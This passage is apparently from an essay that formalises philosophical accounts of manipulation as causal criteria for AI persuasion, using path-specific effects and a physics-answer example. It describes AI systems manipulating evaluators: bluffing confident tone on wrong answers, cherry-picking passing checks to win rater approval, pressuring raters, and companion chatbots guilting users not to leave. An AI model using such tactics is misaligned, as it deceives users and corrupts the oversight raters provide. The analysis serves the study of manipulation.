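# Philosophical accounts of manipulation as causal criteria for AI persuasion

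## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and causal models of a human evaluator

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe or do that most of us regard as less honest than argument and less violent than force. Philosophers have proposed many definitions of it and agree on none. The definition matters for artificial intelligence because people constantly judge what AI systems tell them: a rater scores an answer, a judge decides who won a debate, a user takes or ignores advice. This section calls any such person an evaluator, whatever the AI says or shows them the message, and their resulting judgement or choice the verdict. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies how it depends on its direct causes. With such a model, we can state the rival definitions exactly enough to compare them.

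For example, an AI might answer a physics question and earn reward if the evaluator accepts the answer. It can offer evidence, such as a short derivation the evaluator can check, or it can adopt the tone of someone who is never wrong, or it can do both. Hardly anyone would object to the derivation alone. The tone is more questionable, and the combination is hard to judge because an evaluator who accepts the answer may have followed the derivation, deferred to the tone, or needed some of each.

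In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments close to this one. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor (usually a language model) that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the right answers, a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for a model with a perfect record, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversation persuaded more than a hint that only named an answer. Such a hint contains no argument, so any effect it has must come from trust in its source. The arguments seemed to have some effect of their own, although the tactic most associated with success was flattery. In an exploratory analysis, models in conversation without feedback succeeded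 81% of the time when they argued for true answers and 48% when they argued for false ones, while hints showed no such gap.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons and lets them decide. In coercion, one person makes the alternatives so bad that nobody could reasonably choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a scale of pressure, with none in persuasion, the most in coercion, and manipulation in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a physician who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient, who could have refused, if awkwardly, feels intimidated and agrees to take the drug without being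 convinced.

An influence's position on the scale is not enough to show that it is manipulative, because the middle of the scale holds harmless influences too. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) repeats the old counterexample of dressing up for a job interview, which neither offers an argument nor threatens anybody, but does not seem manipulative. Speaking in a confident tone is similar in many ways to dressing up for an interview.

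Manipulation also includes tactics that don't interfere with the target's thinking. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Joel Rudinow's story of Smith, who fails to talk his way into a psychiatric clinic, climbs a water tower, and returns with a police escort. Smith manipulates the police by influencing their state of mind, and the clinic's admitting officer by making admission the only workable choice. Noggle calls the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation. An AI could use situational manipulation on an evaluator, for instance by making rejection of an answer require an hour of paperwork, but most definitions focus on psychological manipulation.

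### The families of account

One family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs reason. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This condition is very demanding, and guilt trips and flattery don't meet it because their targets still deliberate. Other philosophers therefore say that manipulation impairs reason. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses a person's own capacity to respond to reasons to make that person respond badly.

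According to trickery accounts, influence is manipulative because of the mental state it produces. Deception, for example, produces a false belief. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed widening the idea to any attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them, including attempts to induce unwarranted guilt or misdirect attention. Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about whether the resulting state must actually be faulty or whether it is enough that the influencer thinks it is.

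Trickery accounts fit nagging and emotional blackmail poorly, since the victim may believe nothing false. Pressure accounts cover these cases, in which the manipulator attaches a penalty to refusal that is too small to amount to coercion. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Covertness accounts focus on the target's awareness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk cites a counterexample in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still be influenced by the smell.

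Another approach considers the influencer's intent rather than the effect on the target. On Klenk's own view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. The manipulator can be indifferent and need not wish anyone ill. Klenk adds that the account can apply to machines if we consider a message's function instead of anybody's intention. Some definitions also include harm. Anne Barnhill's requires that the influence make people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the context probably, against their self-interest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along several such dimensions.

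Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation is adequate. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the paradigms more or less closely and no sharp boundary separates them from other kinds of influence. If Cohen is right, a formal criterion can capture at most one part of the concept.

The disagreement also appears in documents that guide work on AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest and rational argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation subverts that scrutiny. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the AI says it will sound authoritative because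 people tend to defer to that tone, and the evaluator understands this and defers anyway. Under the first test this is probably not manipulation, because nothing is hidden, but under the second it still might be.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question of which influences are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The two are easy to confuse when using these definitions. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's fears to find a hidden bomb is clearly manipulating the terrorist, but few people would condemn the manipulation on balance.

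Philosophers disagree widely on the evaluation question. Some hold that manipulation always counts morally against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Marcia Baron defends the weaker view that the presumption against manipulation sometimes doesn't apply at all, as is plausibly the case for a feint in sport. Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

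One could settle both questions together by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects that moral argument works better when the word refers to objective facts, which can then serve as reasons for condemning the act. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is fairly close to the moralised definition because it calls manipulation a harmful subset of persuasion, but it also names the process it describes as harmful.

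Wood's preference suits causal modelling, because a causal model can represent that a tone of voice changed a verdict, and how, without implying that the change was bad. The identification question is still not purely causal, because "faulty belief" requires a standard for what counts as a fault, and for emotions that standard is open to argument.

### Variables, interventions and paths

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition of a structural causal model. Each endogenous variable, meaning one that the model explains, has a structural equation that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. The exogenous variables represent everything the model leaves out, and all the chance in the model comes from them. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to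 its starting point.

In their example, a system shows posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect whether the user clicks. A causal path is a chain of arrows from one variable to another. Two paths lead from posts to clicks, one direct and one through opinion. Opinion is a mediator, a variable on a path between a cause and its effect.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Fixing a user's opinion this way removes the arrow from posts to opinion. This is different from selecting users who already hold that opinion, since they may differ from other users in other ways. Y<sub>x</sub> denotes the value that Y would take under do(X = x). These expressions can be nested, for example to ask how often a user would click on a neutral post while holding the opinion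 that a polarising post would have produced. The equations give this question a definite answer even if no user is ever in that state.

Nested questions of this kind are what make it possible to separate paths. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, starts from a difficulty. Holding a mediator fixed closes the path through it and so isolates the direct effect of a cause. But there is no variable to hold fixed on a direct arrow, so the indirect effect cannot be isolated in the same way. Pearl's solution switches arrows off instead:

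1. Choose a reference value x* for the cause, a new value x, and the paths of interest.
2. Let the change from x* to x spread along the chosen paths only.
3. Wherever an equation takes an input by any other arrow, give it the value that the input would have had under x*.
4. Compare the outcome with the outcome under x*. The difference is the path-specific effect.

The reference value serves as the baseline. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the method to AI systems that could gain by manipulating people, and uses a default action as the baseline. The level at which the other paths are held can greatly change the result. In Pearl's hypothetical example, a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level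 of zero, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a positive dose.

Modelling the AI requires two more kinds of node. A decision node represents the AI's choice and has no equation until the AI adopts a policy, a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. A utility node represents the quantity the AI maximises. A graph with these nodes is a causal influence diagram, and adding a policy to its equations turns it back into an ordinary causal model.

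*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability. A recommender observes the preference and offers comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and the recommender earns 1 if the user watches. Always matching the preference and always offering the addictive content are both optimal policies. They have the same causal graph and earn the same reward, but an intervention on the user's equation can distinguish them. If the equation is replaced with that of someone who isn't tempted by addictive content, only the matching policy still earns a reward.

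This graph has no node between content and watching, so no statement about paths can separate the helpful policy from the manipulative one. Separating them would require splitting that arrow, for example into one path through enjoyment and another through compulsion. Any definition of manipulation in terms of paths depends on the choice of nodes, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the right choice is often ambiguous.

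### The running example: evidence and authority

The physics answer needs only a few variables. M is the message. Its baseline version states the answer in a neutral tone without support, and the AI can add evidence, a confident tone, or both. E is 1 if the evaluator understands evidence for the answer and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the evaluator feels that the message carries authority and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the evaluator accepts. Arrows run from M to E and from M to C, and then from E to V and from C to V. There is no arrow straight from M to V and none between E and C, so the message can reach the verdict by exactly two paths:

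- M → E → V, through evidence understood
- M → C → V, through felt authority

For simplicity, suppose that including evidence always sets E to 1 and that a confident tone always sets C to 1. The probabilities of acceptance, invented for illustration, are these:

| | No felt authority (C = 0) | Felt authority (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence understood (E = 0)** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Evidence understood (E = 1)** | 0.5 | 0.9 |

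A structural equation is deterministic, so the chance must come from an exogenous variable. Let U be drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, representing everything else about the evaluator on that occasion, and let V be 1 whenever U is below the probability in the table. An evaluator with U = 0.45 accepts on the evidence alone but not on the tone alone. One with U = 0.7 is among the 40% of evaluators who, under this equation, accept only when both are present. Other equations would give the same four probabilities with a different mix of evaluators, so comparing acceptance rates between groups is not enough to show which equation is right.

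M is the AI's decision node. If the AI's utility is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, its best policy is to send evidence in a confident tone, which raises the probability of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.9. Evidence alone raises it by 0.3 and a confident tone alone by 0.2. These add up to less than the joint rise of 0.7, so dividing that rise between the two paths requires care.

The path through C is not necessarily the manipulative one, because confidence from a source that is usually right is some reason to accept what it says. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback after each question came to rely on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time, so trust in a source can follow its record. The example doesn't specify whether the AI's answer is correct or whether its record justifies its tone.

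### Four kinds of condition

In a model like this one, a definition of manipulation can turn into requirements of four kinds.

A *path condition* concerns which causal paths carry a message's influence. An example is "The message must not raise acceptance through felt authority." Such conditions follow most naturally from accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason. Checking one requires a causal graph with the right mediators, its equations, and a baseline message for comparison.

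A *response condition* concerns how the verdict responds to facts, reasons or awareness, regardless of the path the influence takes. One could add a variable for whether the answer is correct, intervene on it, and see whether the verdict changes. Or one could tell the evaluator what the AI is doing and see whether the influence persists. A message that works entirely through E may still fail the first test if the AI can find a convincing derivation for wrong answers as easily as for right ones.

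A *selection condition* concerns why the AI chose one message over others, which the wording alone does not settle. In Klenk's example, the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Modeling a selection condition requires the decision and utility nodes, and one way to test it is to change what the AI stands to gain and see whether it still sends the same message. This part of the analysis also includes instrumental control incentives, which exist when an AI can gain by influencing a given variable as a means to its reward.

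An *outside standard* is a norm or value judgement that a criterion needs but the causal model does not contain. For example, a criterion based on harm needs a ranking of outcomes as better or worse for the evaluator, and one based on unwarranted guilt needs a view about how much guilt the situation warrants. A modeller can always add a "harm" variable with its own equation, but that equation encodes a judgement someone has already made.

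Many definitions combine several of these conditions. Barnhill's definition requires direct influence on someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, which is a path condition. It also requires that the person fall short of certain ideals, and that they do so in ways that typically or probably go against their self-interest. Both of these requirements need an outside standard.

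## Bypassing reason: influence that does not pass through deliberation

A common first thought about manipulation is that it bypasses reason. An argument works only if the evaluator thinks about it, whereas a manipulative message seems to work without this thought. Recent AI research often builds on this idea. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation often uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass scrutiny, as when emotional framing changes a judgement regardless of the argument's merits.

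This account is the easiest to translate into a condition on causal paths, because a bypass is a path that avoids something. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the path must avoid.

### What it could mean to bypass reason

On the literal reading of "bypassing reason", deliberation contributes nothing to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal message that makes people drink Coke, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well. Robert Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* includes a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied conditioning, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Soon he was lecturing from the hallway, presumably without ever having deliberated about where to stand.

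Eric Cave describes a less exotic kind of bypass, which he calls "motive manipulation". It works by engaging motives the person is not conscious of, rather than their concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they miss the opening. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

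Joseph Raz has a looser account, on which manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this view, the target may deliberate at length, but a non-rational influence affects the deliberation. An example might be a rater who weighs an answer carefully while in awe of its author.

These ideas correspond to different graphs. Let M be the message, D the evaluator's deliberation, and V the verdict. In the Coke case, M reaches V by a path that does not contain D. In the case of the awestruck rater, the path is M → C → D → V, where C is the feeling of authority. This path contains D, so a condition that covers only paths avoiding D would exclude it. To capture Raz's idea, we would have to identify the paths that enter D through something non-rational, which requires knowing which inputs are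 non-rational.

### The path condition

The literal reading is easier to state. Let m be the message the AI sends and m₀ the baseline message. Let Z stand for the mediators on the paths that avoid D, and suppose for simplicity that Z and D don't affect each other. Write D(m₀) for the state deliberation would be in under the baseline message, and Z(m) for the state the other mediators would be in under the actual one. The bypass effect is then

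B(m, m₀) = P(V(D(m₀), Z(m)) = 1) − P(V(D(m₀), Z(m₀)) = 1)

It is a path-specific effect, the change in the probability of acceptance when deliberation proceeds as if the evaluator had received the baseline and everything else responds to the actual message. A direct arrow from M to V would also count as a bypass, and V would receive the actual message m along it.

A message bypasses deliberation, relative to the baseline, if B is not zero. A designer could require B = 0 for every message the AI might send. Applying this rule to each evaluator separately would be safer, because a tone that wins over one fifth of evaluators and puts off another fifth has an average effect of zero.

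A stricter condition requires that deliberation play no part at all. A message meets this condition if it would still produce all the same verdicts with deliberation frozen at its baseline state. The imagined Coke advertisement meets it, but very little that an AI might plausibly say to a rater would, so the weaker condition is more useful.

Either way, the condition concerns influence that succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counts eight types of manipulative cue in a model's messages, including appeals to guilt and fear, and finds that conversations with those two were less likely to change people's beliefs in the intended direction. This is only a correlation, but it shows why we need to distinguish attempts from effects. An appeal to fear that leaves the verdict unchanged has a bypass effect of zero, however manipulative the attempt was.

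### Dividing the effect between evidence and tone

In the physics example, suppose that deliberation consists only of understanding the evidence (E) and that felt authority (C) lies outside it. With E held at zero, the confident tone raises the probability of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.4. A derivation in a confident tone therefore has a bypass effect of 0.2 and fails the test.

It is tempting to conclude that 0.2 of the total rise of 0.7 is the tone's doing and the rest is honest. To see why this doesn't follow, we can write the four acceptance probabilities as one formula:

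P(V = 1) = 0.2 + 0.3E + 0.2C + 0.2EC

The last term is the 0.2 that appears only when evidence and tone occur together. If we measure the effect of tone when evidence is already present, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, twice as large as before. There are at least three ways to do the accounts:

| Method | Evidence | Tone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure each without the other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Add evidence first, then tone | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
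| Add tone first, then evidence | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

All three rows add up to 0.7, and nothing in the causal model favours one of them. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that, in general, such a decomposition is not unique when the formula contains a product term. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) keeps the interaction as separate terms, much like the first row. A theorem of Pearl's explains the other two rows. For a direct and an indirect path, the total effect equals the effect of switching one path on, minus the (usually negative) effect of switching the other off when both are active. Here, switching evidence on adds 0.3 and switching tone off subtracts 0.4, so the total is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. In a linear model, switching a path off exactly undoes switching it on, so the paths' separate effects add up to the total.

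We can't infer from the joint 0.2 how many evaluators needed both. The table below compares the equation from the running example, in which an evaluator accepts whenever U is below the relevant probability, with another equation that yields the same four acceptance rates.

| Type of evaluator | Running example | Alternative equation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any of the messages | 20% | 20% |
| Accepts if there is either evidence or tone | 20% | 0% |
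| Accepts only if there is evidence, whatever the tone | 10% | 30% |
| Accepts only if there is a confident tone, whatever the evidence | 0% | 20% |
| Accepts only if there are both | 40% | 20% |
| Never accepts | 10% | 10% |

In the running example, the joint 0.2 is the difference between the 40% of evaluators who need both and the 20% for whom either is enough. Under the alternative equation, it is the share who need both.

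This matters for blame. Suppose someone complains that the AI got its answer accepted by sounding sure of itself. Under the alternative equation, this is true of some evaluators, because the tone alone would have convinced them and the evidence made no difference. In the running example, it is true of none. An evaluator with U = 0.7 would have rejected the answer without the tone, but would also have rejected it without the evidence. One with U = 0.3 would have accepted it if either had been missing. In both cases, removing the tone has the same effect on the verdict as removing the evidence, so testing whether the verdict would have changed gives us no reason to single out the tone.

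For groups, the right figure depends on the decision, so neither is the single correct measure of how much manipulation the message contains. A developer who wants to know what a confident tone could achieve without any argument should use 0.2. One who plans to train the AI to drop the tone but keep its derivations should use 0.4, because acceptance would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Pearl discusses a similar choice, in which a drug manufacturer considering whether to remove a side effect wants to know how well the drug would work without it.

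The path condition also has a gap when tone and evidence interact. Suppose the acceptance rates were 0.2 at baseline, 0.2 with tone alone, 0.5 with evidence alone and 0.9 with both. The bypass effect would be zero, because it is measured with deliberation at its baseline state, but tone would still raise acceptance by 0.4 when evidence was present. Pearl's aspirin example has the same structure. A cautious designer could close the gap by instead requiring that tone make no difference at any fixed level of E, but this would prohibit more messages.

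### Pressure works through deliberation

Even the cautious version leaves out much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Someone who is being guilt-tripped or constantly nagged may think about little else. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, the patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the physician has weighed a real consequence of refusing.

Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Rejecting the answer has an expected value of 0.6 and accepting it 0.4, so the rater rejects it. Now suppose the AI makes it clear that rejection will bring a long and unpleasant argument, which lowers the value of rejecting by k for the rater. Accepting becomes the better choice once k exceeds 0.2, because 0.6 − k is then less than 0.4. The rater still thinks the answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the verdict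 has changed entirely through deliberation, so the bypass effect is zero.

Pressure accounts start from such cases. Joel Feinberg orders ways of getting people to act along a spectrum of force, from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He puts manipulation and persuasion near the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add a condition about intent. They hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer's main aim shifts from convincing the other person in good faith to engineering assent by pressing on features of that person's motivation.

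We can also write pressure as a path condition, with a different forbidden path. Let K be how bad the consequences of rejecting the answer would be for the evaluator. The message exerts pressure if it raises the probability of acceptance along M → K → V. K must measure the actual consequences, not the evaluator's belief about them, because a warning also works through such beliefs. An AI that warns an engineer that a bridge will collapse if the engineer rejects a correct calculation doesn't create the danger, whereas an AI that promises to be difficult creates the consequences it describes. The graph can represent this difference, because the warning affects only what the evaluator believes about K, but it can't supply the limit beyond which pressure becomes coercion. Kligman and Culver put that limit where the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational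 person to resist, a standard that comes from outside the graph.

There is some evidence that AI systems influence people in this way. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had simulated users say goodbye to chatbots from five commercial companion apps, and judged 37% of the replies to be emotionally manipulative. In a later experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those it begged not to go stayed another 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for those who received an ordinary farewell. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after one of several manipulative farewells. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Many of them seem to have known what they wanted and were dealing with the awkwardness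 of leaving, but less than a minute of chat is a modest effect and we should be careful about extrapolating from it.

Noggle has recently argued that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which would make giving in to it a failure of reason. This seems right for someone who gives in to nagging and regrets it at once. But the rater in the calculation makes no such mistake, since accepting is the better choice given the penalty. Kenton and colleagues give a broader definition, quoted in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024). On this definition, an AI manipulates a person if it benefits from a response that it brought about by bypassing rational deliberation, inducing a faulty mental state, or imposing a penalty for not doing what it says.

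### Harmless influence that avoids deliberation

Tarsney himself objects that the bypassing clause covers too much. An AI might be so trustworthy that people believe what it tells them without deliberating. It might also lead them to wise choices through intuitions and rules of thumb that arguably aren't deliberation. Most people who accept a calculator's answer don't deliberate about it either, and it would be odd to say the calculator manipulated them.

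Tarsney admits to trusting navigation apps blindly while driving, and points out that such an app could easily steer its users past particular billboards or restaurants. Honest directions and a detour of this kind would influence the driver in the same way, through trust and without further thought, so a rule about that type of influence would have to prohibit both or allow both. Tarsney prefers to judge by outcomes, and counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people away from choices they would endorse with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. This is a response condition, and it applies regardless of how the influence works.

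Emotional influence raises a similar problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may help smokers quit without telling them anything new, yet many philosophers hesitate to call it manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule invites people to imagine being treated the way they are about to treat others, and part of the effect surely comes from how that feels. Dressing well for an interview is another case, since one good suit is poor evidence of how someone usually looks.

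One reply is that emotions can be rational, and that fear of lung cancer is a sensible response to smoking. This is plausible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we then still need a way to distinguish rational emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which the bypassing account was supposed to provide.

Sometimes the result also depends on an arbitrary baseline. Patients are apparently more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Suppose this framing effect bypasses deliberation. The survival figure then has a positive bypass effect if the mortality figure is the baseline, and the mortality figure has a negative one if the survival figure is the baseline. The surgeon has to put one of them first, so a strict rule against bypass effects would forbid whichever option we had not chosen as the baseline.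 Some defenders of such "nudges" conclude that deliberately framing a choice can't be manipulative, because some framing is unavoidable. In reply, the encyclopedia gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The unavoidable contact doesn't excuse the deliberate shove. But the shove is objectionable because of why the passenger did it, and that is a matter for a selection condition.

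### When a confident tone is evidence

So far the example has treated felt authority as something outside reason. Whether that is fair depends on the AI's habits. Suppose that half of an AI's answers are correct, and that it sounds confident in 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a confident answer is correct is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

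An evaluator who raises their estimate that an answer is right from 50% to 80% on hearing the first AI's confident tone is reasoning well. A second AI is also right half the time, but it sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Its tone carries no information about whether an answer is right, so an evaluator who reacts to it in the same way is making a mistake.

If the evaluator can't tell the two AIs apart, both have the same graph from the message onwards, M → C → V, with the same acceptance rates and the same bypass effect of 0.2. The AIs differ in how the message depends on whether the answer is correct. To represent this, we add a variable A for the answer's correctness and an arrow from A to M. The bypass effect is still the same for both, because computing it requires setting M by intervention, which removes the arrow from A to M. So we can't distinguish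 honest confidence from bluffing by any condition on the paths from message to verdict.

In practice, the second AI may be more worrying. Carroll and colleagues discuss the observation that language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and suggest that human raters may be fooled into approving of authoritative answers. If so, training on their approval would reward an authoritative tone even when the answer was wrong.

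### Choosing and labelling the nodes

One could object that the model is just too crude, and that "felt authority" should be split into its parts. For instance, a confident tone might lead the evaluator to infer that the AI is probably right (R) or make the evaluator afraid of looking stupid (F). Suppose that without evidence the tone raises acceptance by 0.15 through R and 0.05 through F. If R counts as deliberation and F does not, the bypass effect falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

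A modeller could also make the model coarser by counting everything that goes on in the evaluator's head while they consider the answer as deliberation. This would merge E and C into a single node, so every path would pass through deliberation and the bypass effect would be zero. Another modeller might split the evidence node into following the derivation and being impressed by its notation, and then the bypass effect could be larger than 0.2. These models differ only in how they describe the process, since the AI, the evaluator and the total effect of 0.7 are the same in each.

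More detail helps with some things. If we know that fear of looking stupid accounts for 0.05, we can consider ways to reduce that fear, such as letting raters work anonymously. But adding nodes doesn't settle which of them belong to reason, and we have to label each new node too.

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic processes that are opaque to consciousness from slower, conscious ones. We could assign the labels by counting only the slow ones as deliberation. This would give the labels an empirical basis, but it would wrongly exclude an expert's trained intuition and most ordinary trust. Alternatively, we could count a process as rational if it tends to lead to true beliefs. The label on R would then depend on whether the AI sounds confident mainly when it is right. The label would no longer describe the evaluator's mind alone, and it could change when the developer released a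 new version of the AI.

Labelling a message by how it looks is no safer. In the companion experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had felt. Several of the farewells seemed designed to make users feel guilty, but in the statistical analysis anger and curiosity explained part of the extra engagement and guilt explained none. Because the feelings were rated after the fact and not randomly assigned, the analysis can't establish the causal paths with much confidence. Still, a causal model whose only path ran through guilt would probably have been wrong.

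Carroll and colleagues also worry that there may be no clear boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences, or even between the person and the AI system. An AI may represent people in terms quite unlike ours, so its planning would not look like planning to influence a belief or a feeling, even if it had that effect.

It seems that the bypassing account yields a path condition only after someone has decided what counts as reason, and that decision is an outside standard. Massimo Renzo's account does not require a path around reason, so it depends on how well the evaluator's reasoning responds to reasons once the message has reached it.

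## Impairing reason: faulty beliefs, selected evidence and verdicts that stop tracking the truth

Influence can work through a person's reasoning and still damage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three philosophers whose definitions of manipulation include this idea. Jason Hanna refers to the intentional use of nonrational means that worsen the target's deliberation. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. His definition doesn't mention nonrational means, and such influence need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. For Massimo Renzo, responding badly to reasons means either failing to do what one has reason to do or doing it for the wrong reason.

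Gorin's and Renzo's definitions can cover a case that the bypassing account misses. In this case, everything the AI tells the evaluator is true and relevant, and the evaluator thinks about it carefully, but the AI has left out other relevant evidence.

### Ideals and mistakes

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* describes the ideals that manipulators try to make people violate. These include having true beliefs and attending to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to one's situation, so red herrings and omissions can count as manipulation too. One of Noggle's cases is a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning how much of it pays for overheads, including large salaries.

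Noggle counts temptation as manipulative because desires should conform to a person's own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing restaurants, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he would like to eat, and he sulks to make his preference weigh more with her than it should.

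Claudia Mills has a narrower account, in which the manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. Noggle objects that this leaves out people who work on desires and emotions without offering any reasons. Anne Barnhill keeps the ideals but adds the clause about self-interest.

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends the later "Mistake Account", which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Such mistakes include adopting a faulty belief and giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Read literally, this definition is easier to test than the earlier one, because we can look for a mistake in the evaluator without first working out what the AI was trying to do. Noggle also mentions in the encyclopedia entry that the account can be reformulated in terms of tracking reasons.

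### Selecting true evidence

Advertisers routinely present true evidence selectively. Tarsney imagines a car manufacturer that boasts of a safety award and doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

The persuader can also be entirely sincere. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna and Bob, who are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and deliberately avoids telling him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

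1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The persuader knows of some accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the other person.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

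Giving priority to the strongest points when time is short doesn't count, although Breakey thinks this excuse wears thin in a long conversation.

We can extend the physics example to show how selecting evidence affects an evaluator. Suppose the AI can run checks on its answer, such as comparing it with a simpler problem whose solution is known. Each check passes with probability 16/19 if the answer is right and 6/19 if it is wrong, independently of the other checks. (We chose these fractions to make the totals round.) The evaluator rejects any answer reported without a passing check, and accepts an answer reported with one with probability 19/20.

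An AI gives a plain report when it chooses one check in advance and reports the result, whatever it is. Its answer is accepted with probability 19/20 × 16/19 = 0.80 if it is right and 19/20 × 6/19 = 0.30 if it is wrong. An AI gives a crafted report when it runs eight checks and reports only one that passed, if any did. A right answer almost always passes at least one of the eight. A wrong answer fails all of them with probability (13/19)⁸, or about 0.05, so this AI nearly always has a passed check to report. Its acceptance rates are 0.95 for right answers and 0.90 for wrong ones.

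When there is a pass to report, both AIs send the same true sentence. The evaluator understands it and takes it into account, so all the influence runs along M → E → V and the bypass effect is zero. Drawing the path in more detail wouldn't distinguish the AIs, because the message and the evaluator are the same in both cases. The AIs differ only in how they came to send the message, and setting M by intervention removes that part of the model, as it did with the confident tone.

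The crafted report also illustrates Renzo's claim that manipulators exploit the capacity they undermine. It works on this evaluator because she responds to evidence. It would not affect someone who ignored checks.

### The response condition

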